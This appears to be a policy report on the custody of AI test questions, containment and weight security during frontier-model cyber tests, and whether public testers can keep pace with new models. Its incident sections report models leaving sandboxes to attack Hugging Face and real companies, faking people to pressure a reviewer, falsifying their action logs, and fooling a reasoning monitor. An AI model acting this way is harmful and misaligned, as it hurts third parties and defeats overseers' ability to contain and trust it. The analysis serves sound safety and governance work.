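The errors probably lasted longer because the set was secret. Thousands of mathematicians could have checked a published set, but almost none had access to this one.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own questions, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so the site doesn't need a fixed list of questions. It turns the votes into scores. A lead of 100 points means users prefer the higher-scoring model about 64 percent of the time.

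*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. One company tested 27, according to the version of the paper presented at the NeurIPS conference.

Picking the best of many scores rewards luck as well as quality. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points (one standard deviation). On average, the top score will be about 20 points too high, or about 15 if the company tests only ten versions.

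The study also found that the favored companies got more of the site's data. People ask similar questions from month to month, so a company with many old questions can train its model for future ones. The study reported that such data could improve a model's performance by 112 percent.

The site's operators rejected much of this. Arena, as the site now calls itself, replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider may test as many versions as capacity allows. It estimates that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Users prefer a model with an 11-point lead about 52 percent of the time. Arena also objects that the 112 percent figure came from a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge rather than from users' votes.

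The last objection is a good one. The argument about luck is harder to settle, because the bonus depends on how many votes each version had received when the company chose among them. Arena is right that new votes remove the bonus, but buyers and journalists give a score the most attention in the first days after a release.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The study began after researchers at Cohere, an AI developer, noticed that the site was showing their model to users less often than proprietary models, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Arena replied that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

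The operators promised to state in their policy that every provider may test several versions, and to mark retired models. They would also label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models at once. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label and keep about three-quarters of the bonus in the example. The two sides still disagree about the main charge. The conference version of the study still calls the private testing undisclosed, and Arena still has its reply online.

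### Two tests with government backing

In July 2026, NIST started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a program in which developers never receive the test data. It belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, which is separate from CAISI. Outside organizations supply original datasets that nobody else can get, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. The supplier may keep a copy of its dataset, so NIST may not be the only holder. If a supplier also developed models, NIST would have to avoid testing them on that supplier's data.

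AITE is still very small. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests and one open-source example model from fall 2025. One test has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. Another uses 10,000 images of DNA data, and in the third, models try to spot emergencies in 3,000 trials. In a road map, NIST (2026) foresees hundreds of tasks but gives no dates because growth depends on capacity and interest.

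The DNA test shows how much a tester can publish without giving away the questions. NIST explains in its specification that a model is given an image of a small region of the genome and a list of claimed genetic variants, and must decide whether the whole list is correct. The data dates from April 2026 and focuses on difficult regions. The score is the average of the rate at which the model approves faulty lists and the rate at which it rejects correct ones. A model that approved everything would therefore have an error rate of 50 percent, no better than guessing, even if nearly all the lists were correct.

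NIST will post results for all submitted systems on the website, with the names of the models and measures of uncertainty. Developers therefore can't submit a model and then hide a bad score, though they can decline to take part. NIST also plans harder tasks as models improve.

GenAI, another NIST program, forbids participants to examine the test data, so NIST relies partly on their honesty. With AITE, NIST doesn't need to trust developers as much, but they have to trust NIST with their models. NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect both models and data as "controlled unclassified information". This category of sensitive government information is below secret, so AITE could not hold questions about nuclear weapon design. A developer might also hesitate to hand over its best model on these terms.

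DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, is much closer to the dangers that worry governments. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, published the benchmark's results in October 2026. DualChem was the first benchmark to come out of the company's February 2025 research agreement with CAISI, now CAISSI. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts advised on the scope and the types of question. Chemists wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them.

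The DualChem questions concern work that could serve either research or harm, such as making and purifying a substance. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models averaged about 50 percent and the best reached about 67 percent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored around 32 percent alone and 48 percent with a model's help. Models often identified a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway.

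Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning that they learn the test instead of the skill. Scale has therefore withheld the questions. It did not say in its announcement who owns them, whether CAISSI has a copy, or who will replace them when they are no longer useful. The FrontierMath dispute suggests that Scale should specify these things. In June 2025, Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale. Nothing suggests that Meta has seen the questions, but Scale could easily publish a rule against it.

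The partnership made findings public while the federal center was publishing no reports of its own. That is an advantage of working with a private company, although outsiders still can't rerun the test.

### Public, developer or private custody

A private trustee would be an independent organization that holds test questions for the public and is barred from showing them to any developer. Epoch came close to this role with the Tier 4 problems it did not share.

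| | Government body | Developer | Private trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Can classify questions and prosecute leaks | Keeps outsiders out but sees everything itself | Depends on its contracts and security budget |
| Renewal | Often slow | Fast and well funded | Depends on steady income |
| Validity | Can use classified and operational data | Knows where models fail but may pick flattering questions | Can recruit specialists from many fields |
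| Outside checking | Inspectors and courts, within the limits of classification | Whatever the developer publishes | Whatever its contracts and charter require |

Developers are the worst choice for keeping test questions secret, because they are the people who most need to be kept from seeing them. A government can offer the strongest protection, and only a government can lawfully hold classified material. A trustee can protect ordinary questions well if its funders have no right to see them. Epoch's main mistake was accepting a contract that gave its funder ownership and access, and another private organization could refuse such terms.

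Developers are best at renewing test questions. In November 2026, OpenAI published MedChemBench, a set of 99 questions on drug chemistry, along with its own models' scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2 percent, according to *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By contrast, 20 months passed between Scale's agreement with the government and the release of DualChem.

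Tests become outdated faster than that. The testing company Artificial Analysis has nine tests in its main index and lists 14 others as "legacy" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Some of the nine are harder versions of retired tests. GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of FrontierMath's Tier 4 in one run, and by June 2026 Fable 5 had reached 88 percent on the corrected version. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the test clearly has little room left to measure further progress.

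Regularly replacing test questions might not be very expensive. A custodian that held 600 questions and replaced a quarter of them every three months would need 600 new ones a year. At an assumed $2,000 each, they would cost $1.2 million, or 12 percent of CAISI's budget. Finding enough experts to write them could be harder than finding the money, particularly for a government that requires them to have security clearances.

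A test's validity depends on who writes and reviews the questions as well as on who holds them. One strength of MedChemBench, a developer's test, is that OpenAI could break the results down in detail. It found that Astra earned 95.4 percent of the points for molecular structures but only about half of those for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. The test's weakness is that its questions come from 117 papers and patents. One question asks a model to predict the results of experiments that its source reports, and OpenAI acknowledges that it can't rule out that a model read the answer during training. New experimental data, which AITE's suppliers are supposed to provide, would make this much less likely.

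The best custodian therefore depends on the test question. Governments should hold questions that contain state secrets or would help someone build a weapon. A private trustee, paid partly from public funds, looks better for the rest, because it can recruit widely and no official can order it to stop publishing. Developers should keep writing their own tests for use during training, but the scores are weak evidence for anyone else. Esposito and Zhang arrive at a similar mixture: protected questions that the custodian keeps replacing, published procedures, independent governance and steady public investment.

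### How outsiders can check a secret test

A secret government test could contain errors, measure the wrong skill or favor one company's models for years without anyone outside noticing. The classified hacking tests that Trump ordered are the extreme case, since outsiders can't see the tasks or the rules around them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says the 132 pages of records that the government gave to Protect Democracy in September reveal the framework only "very partly". It is reasonable to worry about undetected mistakes, because FrontierMath had errors even though Epoch had much more freedom to discuss its test than the NSA has.

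A government can answer part of the objection by publishing its methods, as NIST does for AITE. Critics can then dispute the choice of task or the scoring formula without seeing the questions. Esposito and Zhang distinguish this procedural transparency, which makes a test more valid, from publishing the questions, which ruins them.

A description of the method wouldn't have exposed FrontierMath's errors, but publishing a random sample of questions might have. If 42 percent of the questions in a test are faulty, a sample of 12 will contain about five faulty ones on average, and the chance that it contains none is less than 0.2 percent. The sample has to be random, so someone other than the custodian should draw it, and it has to reach experts who can recognize a mistake. A small sample is much worse at detecting rare errors. If only 5 percent of the questions were faulty, a sample of 12 would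 contain none of them more than half the time.

Custodians can also publish questions when they retire them. Outsiders could then recheck old scores, although the model might have been on sale for a year by then. Custodians could also compare a new model's scores on the published questions with its scores on secret ones of equal difficulty. If it does much better on the published questions, it has probably memorized some of the answers.

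None of this works for questions about weapons, because instructions for making a nerve agent remain just as dangerous after they are retired from a test. Outside experts with security clearances would have to review those questions instead, and publish at least how many they examined and how many they found faulty. The agency that wrote the test should not choose the reviewers. The reviewers should also be free to report that a test is bad, even if they can't explain exactly why.

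## Keeping models contained and their weights secure during tests

Testers of advanced AI have to prevent a model from getting out of its test environment and attacking real systems, and prevent outsiders from getting in and stealing the model's weights. Precautions against one danger can make the other worse. For example, testing a model away from its developer's systems makes it less likely to reach them if it gets out, but keeping a copy of the weights outside the developer's facilities gives thieves another target.

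In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed that models had acted against real people or companies during tests. The test environments belonged to a developer, a contractor and a government body, so the cases allow a rough comparison of these three kinds of operator.

### Hugging Face noticed first

OpenAI ran its test on its own systems, using a public set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, and had switched off some of the models' safeguards. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it, broke into part of Hugging Face's systems looking for ways to cheat on the test, and copied four private code repositories.

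OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, includes a timeline with several missed warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees a model reach the internet without permission during other work |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, and they decide it can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that models have taken control of an internal service, and shuts the service down |
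| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Models break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which has detected and contained the attack, announces it without knowing whose models were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | A new alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to stop the test |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen passwords and keys, and OpenAI realizes that its models were probably the attackers |

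On July 17, OpenAI was asking Hugging Face about an attack that OpenAI's own models had carried out. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on July 21 and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but nobody at OpenAI had connected that alert with Hugging Face at the time.

The June 27 decision to let the test continue matters most for who should run such tests. The alarm had worked and staff had traced it to the right test, but the people who made that decision worked for the company that wanted the results. There is no evidence that commercial pressure affected the decision. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

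Hugging Face also had trouble defending itself. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first turned to a leading American model, but its safeguards hindered the defensive work, and the company then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. OpenAI had tested the attacking models without safeguards, and it has since given Hugging Face access to a less restricted model.

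### One contractor and two developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved environments built by the testing company Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies.

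In the most serious case, a model took passwords and several hundred rows of data from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped.

Anthropic began its search on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had found the three incidents by the next day, and it notified Irregular and the victims on July 27. Neither of the two victims it reached had noticed the intrusions, which might have stayed hidden for much longer without OpenAI's accident.

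A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. Anthropic's first search had missed some of the relevant transcripts, which staff found while collecting material for METR's planned investigation. Preparing for an outside investigation had thus improved the company's own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger subsequent search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

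Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. By September, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that its models had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that they were attacking real systems. The July explanation was more favorable to Anthropic, which sells the models. Anthropic attributes the mistake to its hurry to disclose, and it corrected the record publicly.

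Meta's case came out through the press. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Anthropic, which used the same contractor, said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The different responses suggest that nobody had settled in advance who would be responsible.

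The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the Anthropic incidents as a supply-chain problem in evaluations. A contractor that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake in all their tests. A shared public facility would have the same weakness, but a single fix would protect everyone using it. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they test its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking.

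### A government tester's incident

UK AISI also had an incident between July 25 and July 28, starting four days after OpenAI's disclosure. It was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer reviewing it, who refused.

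UK AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and had not told them what they must not do there. The incident was neither a breakout nor a misunderstanding. On July 28, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Later that day, UK AISI cut off all its users' access to the models under test and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. UK AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

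UK AISI accepts that it should have reconsidered the risk of internet access sooner as models improved. It had relied on general security monitoring instead of a system designed to monitor the test. In December, it also reported that it had made a setup error on its hardest cyber range, which gave models extra access at the start.

| Tester | Environment | Internet access | Delay before the tester noticed |
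|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own | Blocked, but the models got through | 11 days after the models got online, despite earlier warnings |
| Anthropic | Built by Irregular | Open by mistake | About three months for the April case, seven for the January one |
| Meta | Irregular involved | Open by mistake | Not public |
| UK AISI | Its own | Open on purpose | About three days |

UK AISI, the government tester, noticed fastest, but there are too few cases to conclude that governments are better at noticing. It also took the most obvious risk, since it was the only one of the four to open the connection on purpose, so public ownership alone doesn't keep a model contained.

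### What METR could and couldn't investigate

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate its models' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate.

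They found that about 1,200 copies of OpenAI's models, which the company had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the copies joined the attack on Hugging Face. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR checked, the model had falsified part of the record of its actions. The changes were small, but they are a good reason to store test logs where the model can't alter them.

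METR's remit did not include OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, so METR could explain much about why the models attacked, but not why staff let the test continue in June. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, except a general account of the investigation's scope and terms. METR believed the cuts did not affect its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. But it admits that it was wary of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its editing decisions.

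Several readers who commented on the forum version of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* thought these limits too tight, and one refused to call the work independent. They also objected that the researchers could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and locked it away. This reduced the risk of theft or another accident, but also prevented outsiders from rerunning the model under different conditions. One reader wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, gets when it investigates a plane crash.

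Anthropic has offered METR broader terms, under which METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents yet. It has proposed that all AI companies log such events and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

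### Should test environments be online?

For a generation, technology companies have kept dangerous software in sealed sandboxes. Some specialists now want to connect AI tests to the internet, at least partly because a sealed test may understate what a model can do. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, argues that a test should be as close as possible to the real threat (Insurance Journal, *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks*, 2026). A real attacker can look things up, download tools and rent servers, and a model that can do none of these might fail a task it could complete with internet access.

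Models took unauthorized actions in ten of UK AISI's 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first review found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. These rates aren't directly comparable, because UK AISI also counted failed attempts and many of Anthropic's runs may not have had a working connection. But one in 12 is far too high for a routine test, even if most of the actions have no effect.

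Sealing the environment isn't enough either, since OpenAI's was meant to be sealed. As a compromise, UK AISI will require its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, limit which parts of the network a model can reach, and use a system that monitors the test as it runs and can block the model's actions.

The design of the monitor also matters. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the victims were simulated. A monitor should therefore check what the model is connected to rather than rely on the model's reasoning.

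### Who can stop a test on a military range

On an American military range, the commander is responsible for safety, no matter who owns the weapon. Before a rocket launch, safety staff work out where the rocket may fly. During the launch, an officer who doesn't work for the rocket's owner tracks it and can destroy it if it goes outside those limits. The destruct system is separate from the rocket's guidance, so a fault in one won't disable the other. Many rockets now carry an automatic version that applies the rules without waiting for a person.

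The ranges also quantify acceptable risk. The Range Commanders Council, which writes their common standards, recommends that a mission cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the public. If all 114 missions at Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg in 2024 had reached that limit, the expected total would have been 0.0114 casualties, or about one every 88 years at that launch rate.

An AI test could have a safety officer too. If OpenAI had given someone outside its research team the power to stop tests, and a written rule to stop any test in which a model got beyond its assigned environment, that person would probably have ended the test on June 27, eleven days before the models got online. A rule for restarting would have been just as important, because OpenAI shut down the compromised service on July 5 but resumed testing two days later. After a serious launch failure, a rocket normally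 stays on the ground until investigators have looked for the cause.

Giving one party responsibility would also have helped Anthropic and Irregular, which had different understandings of whether the models were online. A missile range's commander can't leave that kind of question to the missile's owner. In AI tests, the obvious party to put in charge is whoever controls the environment's network connections. That operator would test the connections before each run, have the power to stop it and notify any victims. The developer would have to tell the operator which safeguards it had removed and what the model had done in earlier tests.

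None of this requires public ownership. The FAA applies similar risk limits to private companies' launches, and the law could require an independent safety officer at a developer's site. Public ranges have also had accidents. In 1947, a rocket launched from White Sands, New Mexico, flew the wrong way and crashed outside Ciudad Juárez, Mexico.

The analogy is weaker on distance and probability. White Sands is mostly empty desert, and the army can close the highway that crosses it during a test, but the internet has no such empty zone. Engineers can also estimate how often a rocket will fail from earlier flights and tests of its parts, while a new AI model may be able to do things that no earlier model could. A numerical limit for AI tests would be mostly guesswork for now, so rules about when to stop are more useful.

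### RAND's five levels of security

A model's weights are valuable to criminals, rival companies and foreign governments, and a developer can't recall a stolen copy. The version used in a hacking test is especially dangerous to lose because it may lack safeguards. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights describes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attack it should be able to stop.

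| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

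RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, and sending a copy to a public test site is hard to reconcile with that advice. Lahav co-wrote the report, which suggests how few specialists work in this field.

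Under the Federation of American Scientists' plan for CAISI+, the center would need a secure core that meets SL5 before it could safely hold any weights. According to the plan, this would probably take new research as well as construction. Questions about nuclear weapon design would make the site an even more attractive target.

Developers don't meet that standard either, so the weights are already at risk. A small government cluster might even be easier to protect than a developer's data centers, because it could be cut off from outside networks and wouldn't have to serve millions of customers.

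But the developer would keep its own copy, so a public site can only add to the risk of theft. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing a model from its developer. If a public site holds a second copy and is equally secure, the chance of theft from at least one of the two rises to 1 − 0.98², or about 4 percent. If the public site is four times as secure, with a 0.5 percent chance of theft, the total is still about 2.5 percent. If five developers send their models to the same site, one successful break-in could expose all five.

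### Testing at the developer's site or a government one

Most hacking tests don't require moving the weights. The model can run on the developer's machines and send its commands over a monitored link to a simulated network elsewhere. A government or private tester could run that network, control its connections and stop the test, while the developer guarded the weights.

The tester would still have access keys worth stealing. In March 2026 attackers stole a key from METR and used up a substantial amount of its credits for public AI models, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would be much more serious, but the developer could at least cancel the key.

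Tests that need white-box access are harder to arrange, because the tester has to work where the weights are.

| | Developer's site | Government site |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of theft | No extra copy | One more copy to protect |
| If a model gets out | It may reach the developer's own systems | It may reach other developers' models or state secrets |
| Classified questions | The site and some staff need government approval | The government can use its own cleared staff and machines |
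| Power to stop the test | The developer, unless a law or contract gives it to someone else | The government operator |

OpenAI's incident shows the danger to a developer's own systems. On July 19, its models gained administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure, although OpenAI found no effect on customer data. Anthropic reduces this danger by running its hacking tests on separate machines that cannot access its sensitive systems. A developer can isolate tests this way without sending the weights to another organization.

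A government site has the clearest advantage when a test needs both the model's weights and classified questions. However, defense contractors already do classified work on their own premises under government inspection, and an AI developer could build a secure room for these tests on the same terms. Cleared officials would bring the questions and control the test. The weights would stay on the developer's premises, but the room would have to protect classified information as well as the model, and the government would have to trust the security of a building it didn't own.

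## Whether a public facility can keep pace with the models it tests

Governments can take years to plan and build a test facility, while the leading AI developers release new models every few weeks or months. Even a fair, independent and secure facility will be of little use if its tests are too limited for current models by the time it opens. Aircraft makers in the United States faced a slower version of this problem in the 1990s, when American wind tunnels were aging and Europe's were newer.

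### The wind tunnels that nobody built

NASA's *National Facilities Study* (1994), a joint effort with the Defense Department and industry, concluded that no American wind tunnel for developing aircraft had the combination of capability, speed and cost that manufacturers needed. The average tunnel was about 40 years old. Manufacturers were already spending about $12 million a year on tests in Europe, where a new government-funded tunnel was about to open.

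The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, reviewed the study the same year and agreed with its main conclusions. No tunnel in the world met the study's goals, and upgrading one to meet them would have cost too much.

One goal was to make tests realistic. Engineers describe the flow of air over a wing with the Reynolds number, which rises with the size of the wing, its speed and the density of the air. A small model in ordinary air has a much lower Reynolds number than a real airliner, so it can give misleading results. Such errors had caused delays, extra costs or poorer performance in several military aircraft, including the C-5 transport and the B-2 bomber.

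Manufacturers also needed faster tests. The National Transonic Facility, a NASA tunnel in Virginia for speeds close to that of sound, used extremely cold gas to reach very high Reynolds numbers. The cold also slowed testing, and the National Research Council estimated that the tunnel was about a tenth as productive as other large transonic tunnels. The table uses figures from the council's *Subsonic and Transonic Facilities*, in which one run consists of 25 measurements.

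| Tunnel | Reynolds number | Runs per hour | Time for 1,000 runs, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Transonic Facility | 119 million | 0.36 | 116 days |
| New European tunnel | 50 million | 1.5 | 28 days |
| Proposed US tunnel | 28 million | 8 | 5 days |

NASA used the National Transonic Facility mainly for research, where a few very realistic measurements can be enough. Developing an airliner took 20,000 to 25,000 hours in existing tunnels, and engineers wanted to alter a model overnight and test it again the next day. The study therefore accepted a lower Reynolds number in exchange for faster testing. An AI facility will face a similar choice, because its most realistic tests will probably also be its slowest.

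The study proposed two new tunnels, one for speeds near that of sound and one for takeoff and landing. Under ordinary federal procurement, they would have cost $3.2 billion and taken ten years. Commercial-style buying, with design and construction overlapping, might have cut both figures by about a fifth, to $2.55 billion and eight years, but manufacturers would still have had a long wait.

The National Research Council's *Additional Considerations and Future Directions* agreed that federal buying rules added cost and delay. It also warned against having several agencies sponsor the project, because a change in one agency's priorities could put the whole investment at risk.

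Congress appropriated $400 million for the two tunnels in 1994, on the condition that the president ask for at least as much again the next year. He didn't, the project lost its money, and neither tunnel was built. The plan had depended mainly on federal funds because the study had concluded that industry could not finance the tunnels alone.

The financial case was also weaker than it looked. Ending tests in Europe and winding down older American tunnels would have saved the country about $52 million a year, so recovering even the lower construction estimate would have taken 49 years. Nearly all the expected benefit came from the industry's own forecast of an extra $5–10 billion in aircraft sales each year. Companies that fully believed this forecast would have had good reason to offer more of the money. Instead they kept using the old tunnels, which later had problems because of NASA's prices.

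### How quickly new AI models arrive

The median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases was 49 days in the first months of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to one tracker cited by R&D World. At that rate, a single developer would release about 60 models in the eight years that the faster wind tunnel plan needed, and 11 in the 18 months that the Federation of American Scientists allows for setting up CAISI+.

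A shared facility would have to deal with several developers at once. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted the main releases of seven American and Chinese laboratories. They came 38 days apart on average in 2023, 14 days apart in 2025 and 8 days apart in the first half of 2026. At the 2026 rate, a facility that kept each model for 30 days, the longest period in Trump's order, would usually be testing about four models at a time.

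Some of these releases matter more than others. The investor Tunguz found that large improvements in the best available model came only about every three and a half months, and that the rate of releases had been flat since November 2025. The two counts are informal and cover different periods. Still, they suggest that a facility could reasonably save effort by screening every new model quickly and running the full set of tests only on those that do much better than their predecessors.

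The screening couldn't rely on the developer's description of a model as a minor update. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half as much time and money as GPT-6 Astra to break into UK AISI's hardest test network, though its name suggests a small revision.

### UK AISI's race with its own tests

UK AISI's cyber ranges show how long a good test can stay useful. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model averaged 16.

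The simulated company was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network. It also warned that ranges without defenses would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models.

Two more results soon supported that warning. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. A newer version of Mythos then finished it in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, which the earlier version had failed to solve.

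UK AISI had meanwhile started work on harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range was meant to test whether a model could find its own way into a network with no deliberately planted weakness. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

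The range took five months to design, build and secure, but models solved it the first time UK AISI used it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to "hold for a lot longer".

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
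| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models ran without their safeguards, so these results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further caveats from the institute's technical report. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. Its software lacked the latest security updates, and the setup error mentioned earlier had helped the models. The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, used no cloud services.

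Other limits could have made the models look weaker than they are. UK AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide might have improved the models' results.

UK AISI's record counts both for and against public testing. In its favor, the institute had a demanding range ready when the new models arrived, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days before its release, and published the results 18 days later. But its hardest range, after five months of work, was too easy to show whether the next model was better at breaking in.

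A range that the best models can beat still has some uses. Testers can compare how much time and money each model needs to beat it, or turn the safeguards back on and see whether they prevent the attack. They can also run open-weight models on the range, which were six to ten months behind the best closed models in UK AISI's 2025 tests. The first open-weight model to beat Zero Energy will matter a great deal, because nobody can withdraw its weights.

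Tests developed outside government have the same problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored at or near the maximum on three of them, with 98 percent on FrontierMath's Tier 4, 99.9 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on the hacking test ExploitBench.

A private test by the company Irregular has lasted better. Its tasks involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the same model solved 63 percent of the easy tasks and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" group. UK AISI's single all-or-nothing goal is easier to explain to a minister, but a test with several levels of difficulty can measure progress for longer.

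### What limits a public tester's speed

Running the tests was not the main constraint on Zero Energy. The 23 successful runs cost roughly $7,000 in model use if the medians are typical. Twelve consecutive runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would not have fitted into four days, so UK AISI must have run several copies of the network at once. Once an AI tester has built a software range, extra copies need only more servers, whereas a second wind tunnel costs as much as the first.

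Early access to models is a tighter limit, and public spending cannot remove it. UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release only because OpenAI supplied it. Four days were enough to use a range that was already built, but would have been far too short to build a new one. Even the 30 days in Trump's order are a fifth of the time Zero Energy took.

Testers have to design their hardest tests before they see the models that will take them, so they have to guess how good those models will be. UK AISI tracks how quickly models improve by estimating the length of the hacking tasks they can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that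 newer models have since exceeded the earlier projections.

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about twofold during a five-month build and about 14-fold over 18 months. A range designed to be slightly too hard for today's best model will probably be too easy by the day it opens.

The National Research Council recommended designing the new wind tunnels so that operators could later raise the air pressure, and expected this to add only a few percent to the cost. Without this preparation, later upgrades would be very unlikely. UK AISI could similarly leave room in its ranges to add human defenders, newer software or cloud services once models beat the first version. The caveats it has listed are already a fairly good list of improvements to make.

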